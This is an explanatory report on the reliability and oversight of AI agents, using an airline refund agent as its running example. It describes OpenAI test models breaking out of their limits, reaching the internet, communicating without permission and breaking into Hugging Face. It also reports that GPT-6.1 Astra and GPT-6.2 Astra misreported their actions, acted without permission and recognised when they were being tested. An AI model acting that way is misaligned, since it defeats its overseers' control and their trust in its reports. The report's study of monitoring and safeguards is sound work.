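OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security holes, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the company's research network on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. Between 11 and 13 July, models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

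OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May, before the June alert, an internal team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled the next security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, did not see the significance of this earlier warning. They took the affected system offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and restricted what the agents could request. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access. The responders had addressed the weaknesses they knew about but had not recognised the wider pattern of behaviour.

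Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests. On 20 July it linked the tests to the break-in and told Hugging Face, 23 days after the June alert and nine days after the break-in began. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of models responsible, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July, which shows that an emergency stop depends on knowing where every copy is running.

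In June, the test kept running because staff were unsure. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. It is also building software that ends a test if nobody responds, and is specifying who may order a pause. The airline could adopt the same rule of pausing when staff are unsure, because a short hold on payments does little harm.

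OpenAI says its new monitoring, which includes reading the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this one. The alert also would not have helped if staff had again decided to let the test continue.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Outsiders have not examined the June decision in the same depth as the break-in. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an independent review, but only of events between 7 and 13 July.

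### Public incident databases

Companies can learn from one another's AI failures if someone collects reports of them. The AI Incident Database, which relies on contributions from the public, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a more specialised collection of 487 records of public events involving agents, and it separates actual harm from demonstrations. The Replit agent's deletion of a live database counts as harm, while EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because nobody documented any damage to customers.

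Such a collection can show testers what they have overlooked. In 92 of the records, an AI system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that all of the tests involve an attacker. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database by mistake. The airline could go through the 92 cases and check whether its refund agent could fail in similar ways.

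The records often contain too little detail to identify causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases mostly hold high-level information, enough to classify incidents and identify trends. For 390 of the 487 records in the agent registry, the sources contain no information on how any safeguards performed, so the airline can't use the registry to find out which safeguards work.

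Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these databases either, because they do not record how much people used each system. Harm occurred in 24 percent of the 336 records in the registry's main group. This is not the share of agents that do harm, because the group includes many demonstrations by researchers. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the figure to 40 percent. Harm also appears in 54 percent of the records for fully autonomous agents and only 8 percent of those for agents that ask for approval. This difference does not show that approval makes agents safer, because nearly all the records for the approval group are researchers' findings, which rarely involve harm whatever the agent's autonomy. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to calculate failure rates or rank companies, and they disclose that their employer sells security products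 for agents.

Many incidents never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six steps an incident must pass. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the report then has to be picked up by a database and judged relevant. If half of the incidents that reached each step passed it, only one in 64 would appear in the database. Dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker is much more likely to appear than harm from a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes, in ways that are hard to notice, in a country where few people speak English.

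The share of incidents that gets reported also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public attention to AI increases the number of reports, while growing familiarity may later reduce it. A rising count could therefore reflect more failures, more users or more press coverage. Large companies also attract more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company listed with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so this would be unsurprising even if its failure rate were low.

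Researchers can partly correct for distortions in incident counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* combines the counts with estimates of use, allows for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from changes in attention. The accuracy of the usage estimates limits the accuracy of the results.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that the most direct way to get the missing figures is to work with the companies that run the systems and use their internal records. It also recommends logging near misses, which are failures caught before they take effect. Aviation has a well-established confidential system for reporting safety problems, but the equivalents for AI used in healthcare and content moderation are less standardised.

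The refund agent's action gate already produces such a log. If the agent proposes five wrong refunds a day and the gate misses 2 percent of them, about three reach customers each month. If a new model doubled the agent's error rate, about six would reach customers each month, an increase that could be due to chance. But the log would show about 70 blocked refunds a week instead of 35, and the airline could roll back the model before most customers had noticed anything.

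## What standards and laws demand, and the written case for deployment

Before the airline switches on its refund agent, and again after every major change, someone has to decide whether the agent is dependable enough. Older safety standards set numerical targets for dependability. Laws and official guidance on AI mostly list duties and leave companies to show that they have met them. The airline can set out its evidence in a reliability case, a written argument that a system is dependable enough for a stated use.

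### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. IEC (2022) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a valve has to open when the pressure in a tank gets too high.

The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For protection that is needed at most once a year, each level limits the probability of failure per demand, and Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists those limits. For protection that is needed more often, the levels limit dangerous failures per hour:

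| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without protection to the risk they can tolerate. Suppose the pressure in a tank would become dangerous once every ten years, and the operator will accept one burst in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail on at most one demand in 500, which requires SIL 2.

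How often the protection is needed makes a large difference. The airline's action gate misses 2 percent of wrong refunds. If the agent proposed one wrong refund a year, that miss rate would fall within the SIL 1 range. But the agent proposes five a day, so the gate lets through about 0.004 wrong refunds an hour, roughly 400 times the SIL 1 limit. The airline has no reason to aim for a SIL, because a wrong refund injures nobody, but the comparison shows how demanding even the lowest level is.

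Testing alone can rarely show that a system meets these targets. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the hourly limit for SIL 1 would take 34 years of operation without a failure, and for SIL 4 it would take 34,000 years. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, whose rate engineers can calculate from the known failure rates of parts, from systematic failures, such as those caused by software. For systematic failures, it prescribes development methods such as tracing every requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. These methods become stricter at higher levels.

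### Surrounding the model with ordinary software

A language model doesn't fit this scheme, because no particular lines of code implement the rule that bereavement refunds need a death certificate. Another standard method is to measure how much of the code the tests have run, but this reveals little because the model runs much the same code whether its answer is right or wrong. At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI even to correct faults.

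*Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report from ISO and IEC, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class with existing safety standards. For the second, they need additional methods to cover what those standards leave out. For the third, nobody has yet identified adequate methods. The report also considers how a system uses AI, which can range from making safety decisions automatically to running in a separate part of the system that can't affect safety.

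One of its solutions is to have conventional software supervise the AI by checking each output against fixed limits and switching to a simpler backup if the AI exceeds them. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn such advice into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples.

The refund agent already has this design. The action gate is ordinary software with a short specification, so engineers could develop and check it by conventional methods without making any safety claim about the model. This works only if the model cannot disable the gate and a simple rule can recognise a harmful action. A simple rule can check whether a card matches a booking, but not whether a self-driving car's camera system has overlooked a pedestrian. A separate radar can help, although it will also miss some pedestrians.

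### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its main safety duties on high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives credit assessment, recruitment, education and critical infrastructure as examples. The refund agent is probably limited-risk, so the airline must tell customers they are dealing with an AI. If the airline used the same model to screen job applicants, that system would be high-risk. Articles 14 and 15 are still a useful checklist for the refund agent.

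Article 14 covers human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate to the risk, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
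- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The article doesn't specify how quickly the system must stop or how many mistakes a human overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, because the airline could train its clerks on it for an hour and they might still approve almost everything. Testing the clerks with fraudulent refund requests would give better evidence that their oversight works.

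Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to faults and errors, for example through backups and other redundancy. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. The system must also resist outsiders who try to exploit its vulnerabilities, for example by poisoning its training data or crafting inputs that make the model err. Crafted inputs arguably include prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it.

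Article 15 sets no numbers either. A provider could declare an average accuracy of 90 percent without revealing whether the system fails at random or always on the same tasks. The law leaves such details largely to harmonised standards, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers.

Those standards are late. According to Danish Standards, this was their status on 10 July 2026:

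| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved by member states, with publication expected that summer |
| Risk management and cybersecurity | In public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging, the first part of a wider trust framework | In public consultation until 20 August |
| Bias, and data quality | Sent to the European Commission, with consultation expected in September |

The list has no separate standard for human oversight or accuracy. After a standard is published, the Commission must still harmonise it before companies can use it to show that they comply.

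The delay led the EU to postpone the duties. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote on 16 June of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI built into products as a safety component from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Parliament also narrowed the term "safety component". An AI function that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically count as high-risk if its failure would not endanger health or safety.

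The postponement does not affect the Cyber Resilience Act, under which software manufacturers must already report holes that attackers are exploiting.

### Guidance from six security agencies

Official guidance on agents is more specific than the AI Act but not binding. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with two American agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to consider simpler solutions first, including dropping a task that has little value.

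On a strict reading, this rules out the refund agent, which moves money and can open bookings that contain passport details. The airline could reply that the task is low-risk because the gate allows only refunds of up to 500 euros to the original card. The agencies set no threshold that would settle the question.

One of their scenarios resembles the airline's situation. An organisation with an agent that sorts support requests and looks up accounts adds a scheduling component from another company. It gives the component broad access and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses account functions that should require a new check each time, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The airline can prevent this by checking permissions for every refund and keeping those agents separate.

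Several of the recommendations are easy to test. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and an agent should not be able to change its own permissions. The airline can have the agent try to change its permissions and confirm that the attempt fails. Another recommendation, to have redundant agents check one another's outputs, may achieve little if the agents all run on the same model.

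The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also acknowledge that the available tests are weak. Small differences in wording can change the results, and the tests cover only part of real use, which can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They therefore recommend giving agents more access and independence in stages, and withdrawing them after failures.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends blocking network connections by default, naming a person responsible for the agent, and being able to halt the agent immediately,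 if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. Formal guidance will replace this advice.

In May, the NCSC said an agent is not ready if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). The airline can demonstrate monitoring and containment in a drill. It is harder to show that it understands the agent's actions, because a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of how it decided.

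### The American and Chinese frameworks

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI. Pan and colleagues summarise its four functions: "govern" covers accountability and control of changes, "map" the system's context, "measure" testing and monitoring, and "manage" reducing risks and continuing to improve. A company that follows the framework will know who is responsible for the refund agent and which risks it has measured, but it still has to choose its own measures and pass marks. A 2026 NIST draft describes how to do this in four stages: set objectives, design tests for the context, take the measurements, and question the evidence.

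In China, President Xi Jinping called in 2018 for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and officials have repeated the phrase since. It names the right properties but is a political goal with no test for whether a system meets it. China's binding rules are more specific. Interim measures in force since August 2023 apply to providers of generative AI services to the public and deal largely with content, data and users' rights.

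*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets pass marks. Testers ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. These tests cover only what a model says, so an agent that passes could still take a wrong action, such as sending a refund to a stranger's card.

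| Source of the demand | Is it binding? | What the airline could test |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Only where a law, regulator or contract requires it | Failures per demand or per hour |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems from the new dates | Whether the stop control works and the declared accuracy is correct |
| Six agencies' guidance | No | Whether the agent can change its own permissions |
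| NCSC's August advice | No | Whether staff can halt the agent immediately |
| NIST's framework | No | Whatever measures the airline chooses |
| China's call for safe, reliable and controllable AI | Not by itself, though the 2023 measures are | Share of acceptable answers, under the 2024 document |

### A reliability case for the refund agent

None of these documents tells the airline whether its particular agent is ready. Pan and colleagues recommend writing a reliability case before giving a system more autonomy. They show the format with the Californian self-driving records, stating the function, conditions and definition of failure before interpreting any results. A short case for the refund agent might look like this, with invented test results:

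| Element | The airline's entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Answer questions about bookings and pay the refunds that the fare rules allow |
| Operating conditions | Customers who write in English or Spanish about the airline's own flights; refunds up to 500 euros; up to 2,000 requests a day; named versions of the model, instructions, tools and fare rules |
| Failure | A refund of the wrong amount or to the wrong card; access to a stranger's booking; any payment after a hold takes effect. Passing a case to staff is not a failure |
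| Claim | At most one wrong refund per 3,000 requests, and none to a card that did not buy the ticket |
| Evidence | Three wrong refunds in 30,000 test requests; no payment to a new card when 20 testers sent 1,000 hostile messages each; weekly drills in which the hold took effect within 30 seconds |
| Safeguards | Action gate, hourly and daily spending caps, a 15-minute payment queue and a hold button |
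| Limits | Does not cover forged documents, wrong statements about fares, or attackers with many accounts |
| Events that void the case | A change to any named version; a payment to a new card; a failed drill; traffic outside the stated conditions |

The evidence for the first part of the claim is statistical. With three failures in 30,000 independent requests, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 3,900, slightly better than the claim requires.

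The second part needs a different argument, because even if none of 20 testers succeeds, the success rate among similar attackers could still be as high as 14 percent. The airline therefore has to rely mainly on the gate's fixed rule about cards, which engineers can check by reading the code. It can then use the red-team test to look for ways around the gate.

The airline should retest only what a change affects, because it might never have a valid case if every new fare page voided the whole thing. A few hundred questions about one fare may be enough when that fare changes, but the airline should repeat all 30,000 requests, the hostile messages and the drills when it changes the model. For systems that update themselves, Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting update as a repair that needs independent testing and, if the change is important, human confirmation.

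The case can also begin with a modest claim. At first, every refund needs a clerk's approval, and the airline claims only that the agent's proposals save clerks time. Once the airline has enough records of those proposals, it can write a new case for letting the agent pay small refunds without approval.

### The problem of confirming evidence

People who write the case for deploying a system usually want it to go into service, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe, which they will probably find, and may not look hard for evidence that it is unsafe. Nancy Leveson made this criticism of safety cases in other industries in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

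The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Soon after it was completed, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

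Leveson's remedy is to start from the hazards and look for ways the system could be unsafe. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) propose a similar method in *Eliminative Induction*. Whoever writes a case also lists the reasons to doubt each claim, and readers become more confident only as evidence removes those doubts. A company can also pay an independent reviewer to argue against deployment.

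A reviewer of the airline's case might ask how the testers knew that only three refunds were wrong. If their checking software catches only half of the wrong refunds, the upper bound doubles to about one in 1,900 and the claim fails. The airline can answer by planting wrong refunds among the results and counting how many the software finds. The reviewer might also ask whether the gate and the agent read the same fare page.

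This approach still depends on somebody thinking of the right doubt. Removing nine of ten doubts doesn't make a claim 90 percent certain, because the remaining one may be the most important. An independent reviewer is more likely to find it than a team trying to meet a launch date, especially if the airline has agreed in advance that an unanswered objection will delay the launch.

### When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

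Such checks matter only if a company is willing to act on a bad result. OpenAI dropped its planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to the 28 September Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more often went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within a task's limits and keeping it from giving up too easily at obstacles.

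Both faults would have affected the refund agent's controllability. A clerk who relies on the agent's own account of a case could miss an unauthorised step, so the log should come from the refund tool. GPT-6.1 Astra might have scored higher than the model it was meant to replace on a test that measured only completed tasks.

OpenAI has since described its release process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse before public release.

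Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months after the cancelled release. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. An airline that adopted it would therefore need evidence from live requests, with clerks approving the refunds, as well as from tests on a copy of the booking system.
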